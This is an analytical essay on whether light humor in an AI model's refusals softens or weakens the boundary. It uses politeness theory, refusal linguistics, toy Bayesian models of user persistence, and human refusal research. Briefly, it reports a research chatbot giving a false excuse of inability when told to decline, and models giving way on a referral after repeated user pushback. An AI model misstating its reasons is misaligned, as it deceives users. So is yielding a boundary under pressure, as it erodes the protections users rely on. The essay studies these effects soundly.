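# Light humor in an AI assistant's refusals: does it help or undermine the boundary?

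## The question, the terms and one worked example

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that respond to requests in ordinary language. They draft letters, explain test results and write code, but they also decline some requests. An assistant may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, tell a user that it can't access her bank account, or end a conversation with someone who keeps insulting it. Researchers have mostly studied when and why assistants decline. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that this research has left open how the reply works as a social act that can embarrass or annoy the person who asked.

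In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked 22 creative writers to react to a chatbot that refused everyday writing requests in five different tones. When asked for story outlines, the standard version began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and the humorous version began "Whoa there, plot architect! I can't build story outlines for that request". Both decline the request, but it is much less clear that a user would take them as equally final.

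The argument for joking is that refusals are unpleasant to hear, and a light remark helps maintain rapport, the user's sense of being on good terms with the assistant. This gives the user less reason to start a quarrel. Psychologists describe humor between people in much the same way. *Humor Styles, Bullying Victimization and Psychological School Adjustment*, for instance, lists softening conflict in a way that saves face among the uses of humor. (Face, in politeness theory, is the wish to be liked and not imposed on.) That is a general remark about people, not about AI assistants.

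The case against joking in a refusal is that the user may not take the refusal seriously. *Pragmatically speaking* (Monroe, 2026), a thesis on the humor that arises when people talk to AI systems, defines humor as non-serious talk that the hearer need not take at face value. A refusal works only if the user does take it at face value. If a joke makes the whole reply seem playful, the user may treat the "no" as part of a game and continue it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about sympathy, arguing that an assistant's attempts at empathy can weaken its moral boundaries over a long conversation. But its users were simulated, and sympathy is different from joking, so the paper makes the worry about jokes plausible without doing much to confirm it.

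In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its assistant to have, the company hopes for "a playful wit balanced with substance and depth" and for an assistant that can rebuff persistent pressure and manipulation. If joking undermines a refusal, those two hopes conflict when the assistant has to refuse.

### Boundaries, refusals and the clear no

A boundary is a limit on what the assistant will do or discuss, and one that should hold however the user responds. Many of an assistant's habits are only defaults, which the user can change. OpenAI contrasts two requests when explaining its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. A user who asks for help with a bomb runs into a hard safety limit. A user who asks for a roast, meaning a string of comic insults, should generally get one, because the rule against abusive language has a lower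 rank and the user may set it aside. A joke can do little damage around a default like this, since the user was already free to negotiate.

A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines a request or stops a line of conversation. It may enforce any of four kinds of boundary.

Harmful requests are the most familiar kind that an assistant refuses. OpenAI (2025) lists requests for self-harm instructions and for help with a violent act as examples, and says that some categories of request require either a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps with the harmless part and leaves out the rest.

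The system also cannot fulfill some requests, because it lacks the access or the knowledge. Pushing does not help, although the user may not know that. Researchers often distinguish these replies from safety refusals by their wording. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) lists 35 marker phrases for safety refusals, such as "I won't" and "I can't assist", and 52 for gaps in knowledge, such as "no record" and "I don't know". But *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two types share one dominant internal pattern, and that the features specific to each emerge sharply only in the model's final layers.

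Abuse of the assistant is an unusual case because a user who types insults is often not asking for anything. The boundary concerns the conversation itself. The usual measure of success is the re-offense rate, the share of conversations in which the user is offensive again after the system replies.

The last kind involves a user in distress, such as someone who mentions suicide. The assistant may have to decline the request while keeping the user talking. A joke can sound dismissive here even if it would pass unnoticed in other conversations.

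The reason an assistant gives for a refusal may not match the actual boundary. Li and colleagues sort stated reasons into inability, company policy and ethics, with a further class for refusals that give no reason. They describe the first as a *claimed* lack of capability. Humorous refusals are prone to this mismatch because inability is easy to joke about. The chatbot in the study by Qin and colleagues explained that its "creativity circuits just did a backflip and fainted". This explanation was false, since GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, can write a story outline, and the researchers had instructed it to decline.

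A clear no states outright that the assistant will not do the thing asked. This is close to what Li and colleagues call explicit non-compliance, where a phrase directly negates the requested action and the user has nothing to infer. A joke-only reply uses humor to avoid the request and contains no clear no. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) defines a related category for annotators labeling how refusals open. An opening counts as "deflect" if it sympathizes, states the assistant's purpose or asks for more context before any words that decline. Those refusals may still go on to decline, as in "I understand the request, but I cannot", whereas a joke-only reply never does. Li and colleagues have no separate category for joke-only replies. Their scheme codes eleven features that can accompany a refusal, from apologies to statements of principle, but not humor. It does code the redirect, an offer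 of another topic or task made together with the refusal.

### Which jokes count as light humor

Light humor is mild, friendly joking that does not mock the user. Psychologists have a standard way to sort joking, which Martin and colleagues introduced in 2003 with a questionnaire on humor styles. As *No Laughing Matter* explains, it divides humor into four styles, based on whether the humor concerns oneself or other people and whether it builds people up or puts them down.

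Affiliative humor, which builds relationships through banter and funny stories, is the clearest case of light humor. Aggressive humor belittles others. *Cognitive Distortions, Humor Styles, and Depression* includes sarcasm, derision, ridicule and teasing in this style, and none of them count as light humor. Flirting doesn't count either, though it fits none of the four styles. Self-enhancing humor is the habit of staying amused by one's own troubles. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) dropped this style when they adapted the scheme to chatbots in *The Artificial Personality Model*, because it is internal and a user can observe only what the chatbot writes.

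Self-defeating humor is awkward to classify. Psychologists have usually treated it as unhealthy in people, because the joker runs himself down to win approval, although *In Japan, individuals of higher social class engage in other-oriented humor* cites research from Spain that linked it to greater wellbeing. For an assistant's refusal, how the joke sounds to the user matters more. Dregger and colleagues gave 172 people a film-recommendation chatbot with one of several personalities and asked them to rate its humor. The self-defeating chatbot scored 3.47 for *affiliative* humor, higher than the 3.04 for the chatbot that was supposed to be affiliative. Users evidently hear a machine's jokes about itself as friendly, so a mild one counts as light humor, though prolonged groveling does not.

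In the same experiment, sarcasm lowered satisfaction, and friendly jokes did not measurably raise it. Average satisfaction was 2.77 with the aggressive chatbot, 3.51 with the affiliative one and 3.69 with a serious one, and the difference between the affiliative and serious chatbots was not significant. But the chatbots recommended films and no one was refused anything, so the experiment did not test whether a joke softens bad news, which is its supposed advantage in a refusal.

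### One request, four replies

Suppose that a user who is perfectly well wants Friday off. He asks the assistant to write a note from a doctor, certifying that he has the flu, which he will hand to his employer. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

- Plain no: "I won't write a forged doctor's note."
- Polite no: "I'm sorry, but I won't write a forged doctor's note, because you could lose your job over it. I can help you ask your manager for the day off."
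- Joke with a clear no: "I won't write a forged doctor's note. My handwriting is far too legible anyway."
- Joke-only reply: "My handwriting is far too legible for a doctor's note."

The joke with a clear no adds one sentence, the joke, to the plain no, so any difference in how users respond to the two is due to the joke. The joke-only reply keeps the joke but drops the clear no, so comparing the two joking replies shows how much the explicit words matter. The polite no adds an apology, a reason and a redirect all at once, so if it does better than the plain no, one cannot tell which addition helped, which is often a problem in real experiments too.

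Both sides can agree that the joke-only reply is risky. Read literally, it means only that the assistant can't help, for a silly reason, so the obvious comeback is "then type it". A user who writes this may just be playing along. The two sides disagree about the joke with a clear no. People who favor joking expect it to cause less bad feeling than the plain no and to hold just as well, while people who distrust joking expect the joke to partly undo the no.

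The four replies also show how easily a study can miscount refusals. A program that searches for the 35 safety phrases in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* would catch every reply that contains "I won't" but miss the joke-only reply.

### Five outcomes

Whether a humorous refusal "works" depends on what one measures, and studies tend to run together five things that can move in opposite directions.

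The easiest measure to collect is whether the user likes the reply, since a questionnaire is enough. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users see refusals, found that direct refusals scored worst on perceived helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the assistant again. Such scores are evidence about rapport but don't show what the user would do next.

Another question is whether the user understands that the reply is a refusal. The replies users like most may not be the ones they understand best. *Mind the Style* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that friendly styles tend to make a chatbot feel more like a social partner, while direct styles may seem clearer and less warm.

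Escalation is a rise in the user's hostility after the refusal, and it is hard to study with artificial users. Deng and colleagues had a language model play the user and moved it through five stages, from mild confusion through blame and open challenge to weary detachment. This schedule is good for testing how an assistant behaves under pressure, but it cannot show which reply would have calmed a real person, because the simulated user moves to the next stage whatever the assistant writes.

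A renewed push is a further attempt to get what the assistant refused, by repeating the request, rewording it or arguing. Our would-be patient might ask for a blank template, or say that the note is for a character in a novel. Pushing and hostility often both come from reactance, the urge to resist or reassert oneself when something seems to restrict one's freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes reactance as a drive to regain the threatened freedom, and *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* lists anger and negative thoughts as its usual signs. But a push can also be cheerful, which reactance does not explain. A joke seems most likely to provoke this cheerful kind, and there is little evidence about it. Li and colleagues say that they did not test whether the style of a refusal affects users' attempts to negotiate.

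The fifth outcome is whether the assistant itself gives way later on. A user's pushing does not settle this, because one model may hold through ten attempts while another gives way at the second. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) measured something similar with the roles reversed. The chatbot recommended outside help to a user with suicidal thoughts, and the user refused up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals. The four Claude models rarely recommended it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during that phase. They mostly gave way on the referral but kept showing concern for the user's safety, so any claim that an assistant "held its boundary" has to specify which behavior it maintained.

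A joke could improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. Suppose the man who wants Friday off gets the joke-only reply. He laughs, rates it well, does not notice that the assistant has declined, and asks again. This counts as a success on the questionnaire. Now suppose he gets the plain no, calls the assistant useless and closes the window. He likes the assistant less and is more hostile, but he does not ask again and does not get a forged note.

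How much each outcome should count depends on the boundary. If a user asks for something the system cannot do, pushing again wastes a minute or two. If a user asks for help hurting someone, whether the assistant gives way matters far more than whether a few users are offended. If a user is in distress, how the refusal makes them feel matters more than how clear it is, because a person who feels laughed at may stop talking.

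## Politeness theory: why a joke softens a refusal and may make it sound negotiable

A refusal stings even when the refuser has a good reason. The best-known account of this is in Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which they wrote to explain why speakers of different languages soften their words in such similar ways.

Politeness theory divides face into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act is any remark that goes against one of these wishes, and refusing a request usually goes against both. For example, a man who asks an assistant for a forged doctor's note learns from the refusal that the assistant thinks poorly of his plan and that he must find another way to get Friday off.

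A joke can show the user that the assistant has nothing against him, but it doesn't get him the note he asked for. Reactance, the urge to resist a restriction, comes from the loss of freedom rather than the loss of approval. So even a joke that works as intended may leave him fond of the assistant and still pushing for the note.

### The weight of a refusal

Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers judge how badly an act will threaten face by adding up three quantities:

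W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act. D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, which is low between friends and high between strangers. P is the hearer's power over the speaker. R is how serious an imposition the act is in the culture concerned, so asking for a loan has a much higher R than asking for the time.

The heavier the act, the more cautiously the speaker words it. The least cautious option is to say it outright. Next is positive politeness, which means showing liking or common ground, and then negative politeness, which means apologizing, hedging and keeping a respectful distance. A more cautious speaker can go "off record" by only hinting, and the most cautious option is not to perform the act at all.

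Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997), in *Improvising Linguistic Style*, put numbers on the theory when they programmed computer characters to choose their words by it. They let D, P and R each run up to 50 and gave refusing a request an R of 40, higher than every other act on their list except asking someone to do something. They chose these values to illustrate the model and did not measure them. Subtracting 40 from their totals gives the combined distance and power that leads to each kind of refusal, shown here using the doctor's note as the example.

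| Way of refusing | Total weight | D + P when refusing a request | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright | up to 50 | up to 10 | "I won't write a forged doctor's note." |
| Positive politeness | 51–80 | 11–40 | "I won't write a forged doctor's note. My handwriting is far too legible anyway." |
| Negative politeness | 81–120 | 41–80 | "I'm so sorry to disappoint you, but I'm afraid I can't write that." |
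| Off record | 121–150 | 81–100 | "Doctors' notes usually come from doctors." |

Brown and Levinson put joking in the second row, in a passage that Kotthoff (1996) quotes in *Impoliteness and Conversational Joking*. A joke draws on shared knowledge and values, so making one is a way of pointing out what both people have in common. They add that a speaker may joke to change how large the threat looks. Someone who wants to borrow a friend's new car might call it "the old wreck" to make the request seem smaller.

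A joke might soften a refusal by treating it as a small matter. But this might also undermine the refusal, because if refusing is a small matter to the assistant, the user may reasonably wonder whether changing its mind would be too.

### Why heavy refusals leave little room for jokes

On these numbers, a speaker who refuses a request should joke only if distance and power add up to between 11 and 40. Suppose the assistant is fairly distant from the user (D = 30) and the user has little power over it (P = 5). Adding 40 for the refusal itself gives a total of 75, so the assistant should joke. If D is 45 instead, the total is 90 and the assistant should apologize. No one knows which value of D is more accurate. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening presumably feels less distance than a first-time user.

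R matters in the same way. Walker and colleagues gave every refused request the same R, but they say it should also depend on what the act is about. If a refusal had an R of 50, the top of their scale, the total for the assistant with D = 30 and P = 5 would be 85, and the assistant should no longer joke. The theory therefore discourages jokes about weighty matters, because a joke presumes some closeness and a heavy refusal is a bad time to presume it.

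Joking can require a close relationship. Kotthoff describes a dinner in Vienna in 1995 where old friends mocked their hostess for serving cheap wine with the price sticker still on the bottle. Kotthoff argues that only good friends could do this, and that the rudeness shows their friendship does not depend on politeness. Light humor is much gentler than this teasing, but making a mild joke also assumes some familiarity, and an assistant that the user met a minute ago has little basis for assuming it.

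"Weight" in this theory means offense to the hearer, not danger. A bored teenager who asks for bomb instructions on a dare may not mind being refused, so W is low and a joke is polite, even though it matters a great deal that the refusal holds. The formula has no term for how much that matters. Brown and Levinson deal with it separately, by allowing speakers to drop politeness when clarity is urgent, as in a shouted warning. Without that exception, the theory would give bad advice about refusals. As the weight rose, the assistant would move from apologies to hints and finally to not refusing, which in practice often means complying.

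There is also some doubt about the formula. Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, tested it on people with American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds and found that the size of the imposition (R) had no statistically significant effect on speakers' decisions about politeness. This is a problem because R is the term that makes a serious subject a reason not to joke. Grainger, who studied verbal play between nurses and patients, objects that Brown and Levinson oversimplify humor by classing it as positive politeness. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that analysts cannot predict what will count as polite because the people in the conversation work that out between them. If so, the table is at best a rough guide to when a joke is likely to be well received.

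These critics were all writing about people. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) doubts that face is a suitable concept for computers, partly because designers would struggle to turn such a complex theory into rules. A simpler worry is that some users may not care what a program thinks of them. They would lose no positive face when it refuses, so a joke would have nothing to repair.

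### The joke as a way of not answering

Politeness theory treats the joke as something added to a refusal. Linguists who classify refusals have tended to categorize it less favorably. Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz drew up an influential classification in 1990 while studying how learners of English refuse. CARLA, a language research center at the University of Minnesota, reproduces it on its *Refusals* page.

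Direct refusals use words such as "no", "I can't" or "I refuse". Indirect refusals include expressions of regret, excuses, alternatives, promises to accept next time, statements of principle and avoidance. Avoidance can be nonverbal, such as staying silent or leaving the room, or verbal, such as changing the subject, repeating part of the request ("Monday?"), postponing ("I'll think about it"), hedging ("Gee, I don't know") or making a joke.

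The classification groups jokes with postponements such as "I'll think about it", which suggests that a joke might weaken a boundary, since someone who hears a postponement may reasonably ask again later. But the classification is based on how people refuse and not on how hearers interpret the refusal, so it cannot show that a joke sounds as negotiable as a postponement.

It also describes the joke-only reply much better than the joke with a clear no. The scheme's category for remarks that accompany a refusal, such as thanks or "I'd love to", does not include joking. CARLA's account of how refusals unfold is a better fit for that combination. In that account, the part that refuses is the "head act", and other remarks prepare the hearer for it or soften and justify it afterwards. In the page's example, a boss asks an employee to stay until 9 p.m. The employee says they would really like to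 but can't, apologizes, mentions having plans, and adds that they "really can't stay". Despite all the softening, the employee states the refusal twice.

In the reply that combines a joke with a clear no, "I won't write a forged doctor's note" is the head act, and the remark about handwriting softens it. The joke-only reply has no head act, so the user has to infer the refusal from the joke.

The example also shows a problem with copying human refusals. As CARLA explains, delays and explanations can imply that the refuser would have accepted if possible. That is considerate between colleagues, but misleading from an assistant that would not forge the note under any circumstances. A joke can imply the same thing, as the one about handwriting does by inviting the reply "then type it". "I won't write a forged doctor's note. Friday will have to recover without one" is just as friendly and names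 no obstacle for the user to remove.

### Joking to stay uncommitted

In *Humour as a Tool of Social Interaction* (1977), the social psychologists Kane, Suls and Tedeschi raise a general worry about joking. A joke has more than one reading, so the joker can decide later how much of it he meant. He can suggest something, see how people react and, if they react badly, say that he was only kidding. According to *Serious or non-serious?* (2011), Finnish speakers have a set phrase for this, roughly "joke-joke", which they use to turn a remark that could have been serious into one that wasn't.

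A joke-only reply gives the assistant the same way out. Because the assistant never said that it would not write the note, it could still write it without contradicting itself, which it could not do after a clear no. The user has a way out too, because if he answers "then type it" and the assistant refuses again, he can say that he was also joking. He therefore risks very little by asking a second time.

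A joke may weaken even a clear refusal. *The impression management benefits of humorous self disclosures* (2020) reports that humor can make people less inclined to believe what someone discloses. That finding concerns disclosures rather than refusals, but users might likewise be less inclined to believe "I won't" when a joke follows it.

*Getting serious* (Schegloff, 2001) examines one way people mark a shift from joking to being serious, which is to start a remark with "no". In one recorded conversation, a student named Carol turns up without the ice cream sandwich her friends wanted. They say they were only kidding, and she plays along by wailing in a child's voice that she wants one. Then she says, "No they didn't even have any Tab", and explains that what she has brought was all she could find. She uses "no" to show that she has stopped joking, since nobody has said anything for her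 to reject.

Another of Schegloff's recordings, of two couples who are friends, is closer to a refusal. Freda and Rubin are telling Kathy and Dave, who have been invited to use their summer house before, that they have promised it to other people. They insist that Kathy and Dave can go anyway. After an uncomfortable silence, Rubin jokes that the other couple are never going to talk to them again. Kathy repeats the joke, laughs and then says, "No, that's all right." Schegloff is not convinced that the joke and the serious words together cleared the air, and a moment later Freda abruptly changes the subject.

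Schegloff suggests that people tend to hear whatever follows a joke as more joking unless something tells them otherwise. If the assistant jokes before refusing, its "I won't" may sound like part of the joke, so it should signal the change with something like "No, seriously". If it refuses first, the refusal is less likely to be taken as a joke, but the user reads the joke last and is more likely to reply playfully, which could easily include asking again.

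Schegloff did not compare the two orders, and he analyzed a handful of conversations closely without counting how often anything happened. His speakers could also hear one another laugh. A user reading text has fewer cues, so an assistant has reason to be more explicit than Carol was.

### Does a joke imply that the matter is harmless?

Benign-violation theory gives another reason to think that jokes weaken refusals. In *Benign Violations* (2010), the psychologists McGraw and Warren proposed that people find something funny when it seems wrong or threatening but, at the same time, harmless. Tickling, a standard example, is a mock attack that stops being funny if the attack seems real or if there is no attack at all.

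On this view, an assistant that jokes about a request is treating it as harmless. McGraw and Warren say a violation can seem harmless for several reasons, including that the person is only weakly committed to the rule. In one of their experiments, people read about a church that raffled off an expensive car to attract members, and churchgoers were less amused than non-churchgoers. A user who reasons like this might take a joke about forgery as a sign that the assistant doesn't care much about forgery.

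But the joke's subject is what seems harmless, and it need not be the thing refused. "My handwriting is far too legible" makes fun of the assistant's penmanship, while "I won't write a forged doctor's note, though your boss probably deserves one" makes light of the deception itself. The theory therefore gives a good reason to avoid jokes about the harm, and a much weaker one to avoid jokes about the assistant. It also explains only what amuses people, and McGraw and Warren did not test whether an amused person thinks a rule is easier to bend.

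### What a user could infer from a joke

These arguments all suppose that users read something into the assistant's tone, as people do with one another. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) describes formal models in which a speaker weighs being accurate against making the listener feel good and against looking both kind and honest. Such a speaker might say that a friend's bad poem "wasn't terrible", and the friend, who knows how people talk, can infer what the speaker really thinks. A user can interpret a joke in the same way, by asking what sort of speaker would joke while refusing.

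How much a user should infer from a joking refusal depends on numbers nobody has, so the ones below are invented. A boundary is soft if the assistant would sometimes give in when pushed, and firm if it never would. Before reading the reply, the user thinks there is a 0.4 chance the boundary is soft. He also has a view about how assistants with soft and firm boundaries word their refusals.

| Reply | Soft refusers who give it | Firm refusers who give it | Chance that the boundary is soft |
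|---|---|---|---|
| Joke-only reply | 45% | 5% | 0.86 |
| Joke with a clear no | 5% | 15% | 0.18 |
| No joke | 50% | 80% | 0.29 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If 40 of 100 refusals are soft and 60 are firm, joke-only replies make up 45% of the soft ones (18) and 5% of the firm ones (3). So 18 of the 21 joke-only replies are soft, or 0.86. A joke with a clear no appears in 2 soft refusals and 9 firm ones, which gives 2/11, or 0.18. The replies with no joke include 20 soft refusals and 48 firm ones, which gives 20/68, or 0.29.

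With these numbers, a joke-only reply is a strong hint that pushing might work, while a joke with a clear no makes the boundary look firmer than a reply without a joke. The second result depends on the assumption that firm refusers are three times as likely as soft ones to joke and refuse clearly in the same reply. This might be true if people who are sure of their position feel relaxed enough to joke about it. If both kinds did it 10% of the time, a joke with a clear no would leave the chance that the refuser is soft unchanged at 0.4. If the two percentages were swapped, that chance would rise to 0.67.

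The comparison with "no joke" is also unfair, because that row combines plain refusals with humorless evasions like "I'll see what I can do". Suppose that 10% of soft refusers and 60% of firm ones give a plain, clear no, and the rest of the row consists of evasions. The chance of softness after a plain no is then 4/40, or 0.10, compared with 0.18 after a joke with a clear no. Adding a joke to a clear no now slightly raises the chance of softness, although the numbers in the table haven't changed, because most of the reassurance came from the clear no.

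Jokes do the most damage when the user was already unsure whether the boundary was firm. If he starts out thinking that only 2 in 100 boundaries of this kind are soft, as he might for bomb instructions, even a joke-only reply raises his estimate to just 16 in 100.

Finally, a joke tells the user nothing about how firm a refusal is if the assistant jokes equally often in soft and firm refusals. Suppose 40 of 100 refusals are soft, and the assistant replies with only a joke in 25% of each kind. Then 10 of the 25 joke-only replies are soft, which is the original 0.4. This is quite plausible for AI systems, since a developer can instruct one to be funny, as Qin and colleagues did. There is also some evidence that models match their tone to the situation less well than people do. Zhao and Hawkins found that models relied on hedging and indirectness even where people would have been warm. But the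 models did adapt to whether they were supposed to be kind or informative, and the task was giving feedback rather than refusing.

A joke can mislead the user even if it is unrelated to how firm the refusal is, because he acts on the probabilities he believes. If he has learned that people who joke while refusing tend to relent, he will infer a 0.86 chance that the refusal is soft, and he will find out that he is wrong only by pushing.

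### Whether to push again

Thinking that a boundary might be soft is not enough to make someone push. He also has to think that it is worth the trouble. A simple rule is that he pushes if

s × k × G > E + A

where s is the chance that the boundary is soft, k is the chance that a single push succeeds if it is, G is what he would gain, E is the effort and A is the awkwardness of asking again.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the forged note is worth $100 to the man and that pushing works half the time when the boundary is soft. With the chances in the table, his expected gain from pushing is about $43 after a joke-only reply, $15 after a reply with no joke and $9 after a joke with a clear no. If he would pay $5 to avoid the effort of pushing and $15 to avoid the awkwardness, he pushes only after the joke-only reply.

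But a joke may make pushing less awkward, because the conversation is now playful and the user can pass off another attempt as more of the same. Say that awkwardness falls from $15 to $3 after any joke, so that pushing costs him $8 in all instead of $20. He now pushes after the joke with a clear no, where he expects to gain $9, but still not after the reply without a joke, where he expects to gain $15. The joke with a clear no leaves him more confident that the boundary is firm, yet he pushes anyway because doing so is less awkward. This is the best argument against joking even when the assistant refuses clearly, and it doesn't depend on the user misunderstanding anything.

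The two kinds of joke still differ in how long he keeps pushing. Each failed push makes him think the boundary is more likely to be firm. After a joke with a clear no, one failure lowers his estimate of the chance that the boundary is soft from 0.18 to 0.10 and his expected gain to $5, so he stops. After a joke-only reply, he starts from 0.86 and needs five failures before his expected gain drops below $8. This assumes that all he learns from each new reply is that the assistant has refused again. A clear no at any point should make him stop sooner.

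All this assumes that asking again is awkward and that the joke makes it less so. People hesitate to ask a colleague twice because they will see them again. An assistant's user can rephrase his request in a new conversation, with nobody watching. If the awkwardness is equivalent to only $3 to begin with, he pushes twice after a reply with no joke and once after a joke with a clear no, so the joke does no harm.

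## How people use jokes to refuse at work, in unwanted advances and in care

People often turn one another down with a joke, so the effects should be visible in ordinary life. The ideal evidence would be many recordings of joking refusals that show whether the other person then drops the matter or tries again. The available research comes close. Linguists have analyzed recordings of refusals and what the hearer did next, but the refusals they examined most closely were not jokes. Sociologists have interviewed staff who respond to harassment with laughter and banter, but an interview gives only one side's memory of how the other person reacted.

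### At work

In *Politeness, power and provocation*, Holmes (2000) studied humor in recordings from four New Zealand government departments. Some of it was friendly and made differences in rank less obvious, but Holmes connects barbed or confrontational joking with power. A manager can use humor as an acceptable way of staying in charge, and a subordinate can use it to challenge the manager with less risk than a serious complaint would carry.

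In a chapter on workplace humor, Holmes and Stubbe add that joking softens orders and criticism. An order given with a joke is still an order, but this is limited support for joking refusals in general, because a manager's orders are backed by authority. If a manager turns down a request for Friday off and adds that the photocopier would miss the employee, the employee still has to come in, however the refusal was worded.

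An AI assistant's rank relative to the user is less clear. It takes instructions from the user, as a subordinate would, but when it refuses to forge a doctor's note, it makes the final decision, as a manager would. A user who sees it as a subordinate might find a joke cheeky and feel more reactance than after a plain no.

Norrick and Spitz (2008), in *Humor as a resource for mitigating conflict in interaction*, examined how people in open quarrels show one another that they are in conflict and how various types of humor affect the conflict. Their second paper, *The interplay of humor and conflict in conversation and scripted humorous performance* (2010), showed that humor can reduce conflict and that a quarrel can itself become a source of humor. This supports the claim that a joke can limit escalation. It is much weaker evidence on whether a joke stops someone from pushing again after a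 refusal, because two people can laugh about a disagreement and go on disagreeing.

The type of joke matters too. *A Theory of Humor in Interaction* describes joking as a way to control a conversation as well as create intimacy, and that control would be useful to an assistant trying to change the subject. But it also describes how teasing can hurt even people who are close, while confirming their bond.

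### How people hear a refusal without a "no"

The most careful work on whether people understand indirect refusals is about refusing sex. In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) criticized rape-prevention courses that taught young women to refuse with a direct, unexplained "no". They drew on focus groups with 58 female school and university students, and on earlier research in conversation analysis, which studies recorded talk down to the length of the pauses.

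In those recordings, people accept invitations quickly and simply, but their refusals usually include a delay, a preface, a softening remark and a reason. When Mark invites Jane to dinner on Saturday, she waits four-tenths of a second, says "Well", tells him it would be great, and explains that they have already promised Carol.

Jane never says "no", and hearers rarely need the word to recognize a refusal. In another recording, someone offers to teach a friend to program in Basic. The friend pauses, then expresses doubt about getting "all that involved", and the first speaker answers that it's really interesting. Kitzinger and Frith take this as evidence that the speaker has understood, since there is no point in persuading someone who has already agreed. People also react to a short delay. A host who says that her guests can both stay, and hears nothing for four-tenths of a second, adds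 that there is plenty of room. A request that gets a delayed "yeah" can be followed by "please", as if the answer had been no. Parents also refuse small children without saying "no", as they did in many of the refusals in a study of more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen.

By this standard, a user who answers "then type it" when the assistant says its handwriting is "far too legible for a doctor's note" has understood the refusal. Like the host, he is trying to deal with whatever might be causing it.

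A joke is not one of the four features, but it can take the place of one. Kitzinger and Frith did not study joking refusals, though they mention some comic excuses from *The Guardian*, including "I'm teaching my ferret to yodel". An excuse like that may be clearer than a plausible one. Someone who says she is busy on Saturday might be free on Sunday, but an absurd excuse doesn't suggest that another day would work. These were newspaper jokes about refusing, however, and there is no record of anyone trying one on a persistent suitor.

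The women mostly preferred soft refusals. They said that a blunt "no" would seem rude or arrogant, and many recommended "not ready yet", while recognizing that postponing caused problems later. One participant, Pat, avoided "flirty jokey" conversation with people she didn't know well because the playful tone might lead one of them to suddenly say, "okay, how about it?", and she would then have to refuse. An assistant that jokes throughout a conversation might have a milder version of this problem, although light humor is not the same as flirting.

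### Misunderstanding or convenient misreading

Kitzinger and Frith conclude that men who persist after an indirect refusal have usually understood it and don't like it. On this view, "she didn't actually say no" is an excuse. But their focus groups included only women, so they had to infer what men understand.

O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006), in *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, found that young men in two focus groups could recognize refusals that lacked the word "no", including very subtle nonverbal ones. O'Byrne, Hansen and Rapley (2008), in *If a girl doesn't say no …*, described how young Australian men excused rapists by claiming that the man hadn't known. The two papers fit the idea of convenient misreading well, because they show that men can recognize an indirect refusal and that "not knowing" is still used as a defense. *What constitutes a reasonable belief in consent*,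 which cites both papers among others, calls it well established that men and women understand very subtle signs of refusal.

I would not rely on this too heavily, because recognizing a refusal may be easier in a group discussion than in the moment.

 

Kitzinger and Frith also knew of no study that had used recordings of real sexual refusals, so the evidence about how people understand such refusals comes from refusals of dinner invitations and similar requests.

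A third possibility, between confusion and bad faith, is that the hearer understands he is being refused but sincerely thinks the refusal is open to discussion. In the recordings, the speaker who insists that Basic is interesting hopes to change the other person's mind, and the host who mentions the extra room may be reassuring guests who were only being polite. One refusal-skills manual warned that soft refusals can suggest that the refuser needs "a little more urging". Kitzinger and Frith reject this as advice to women because it makes them responsible for men's coercion, but it seems a reasonable description of how a user might treat a chatbot's joke about handwriting.

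Each of the three readings would lead to a different response. The invented examples below answer the joke-only reply to the request for a doctor's note.

| What the user thinks | What he might write next | What a clear no would change |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is joking before it helps | "Ha! Date it Friday, please." | He learns that it has refused |
| It has refused but might reconsider | "Then type it." | He has less reason to expect success |
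| It has refused for good, and he wants the note anyway | "You never said you wouldn't." | He loses the excuse but still wants the note |

A clear no is therefore more useful with a confused user than with one who was never confused. Kitzinger and Frith go further and argue that insisting on a "no" can backfire, because it implies that every softer refusal is open to doubt. This objection is serious when the person refusing is a frightened teenager, but it has little force for an assistant, which can safely say "I won't" and whose developers can make it do so every time.

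### Bar and restaurant staff

Joking does not seem to be an obvious way to reject an advance. Goodboy and Brann (2010), in *Flirtation Rejection Strategies*, held focus groups with 21 college students and identified nine methods. Five were behavioral, such as leaving, ignoring the person or using a phone. The four verbal methods were mentioning a partner, giving brief answers, being polite and being insulting. None of the nine categories is humor, although politeness could include some jokes, and 21 students will not have thought of every method.

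Staff who serve drinks have more reason to keep things light. For *Employee experiences and perceptions of sexual harassment in hospitality*, Waudby (2012) interviewed 18 women who worked in bars in New Zealand. Banter came up repeatedly, but usually as something staff tolerated or joined in with rather than used to refuse. One of the women, Kat, accepted innuendo as part of the job but relied on plain words once a customer reached her limit. She said that a worker had to be strong enough to say "oh no, too far".

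Kat also gave one of the few accounts of how men respond. She said that embarrassing a man in a rowdy group sometimes stops him, but sometimes makes him defensive and his behavior worse. This is evidence against put-downs rather than light humor, and it suggests that an audience makes escalation more likely. Another worker, Rachel, thought that drunk customers mistook the ordinary friendliness of good service for a sign that their advances might succeed.

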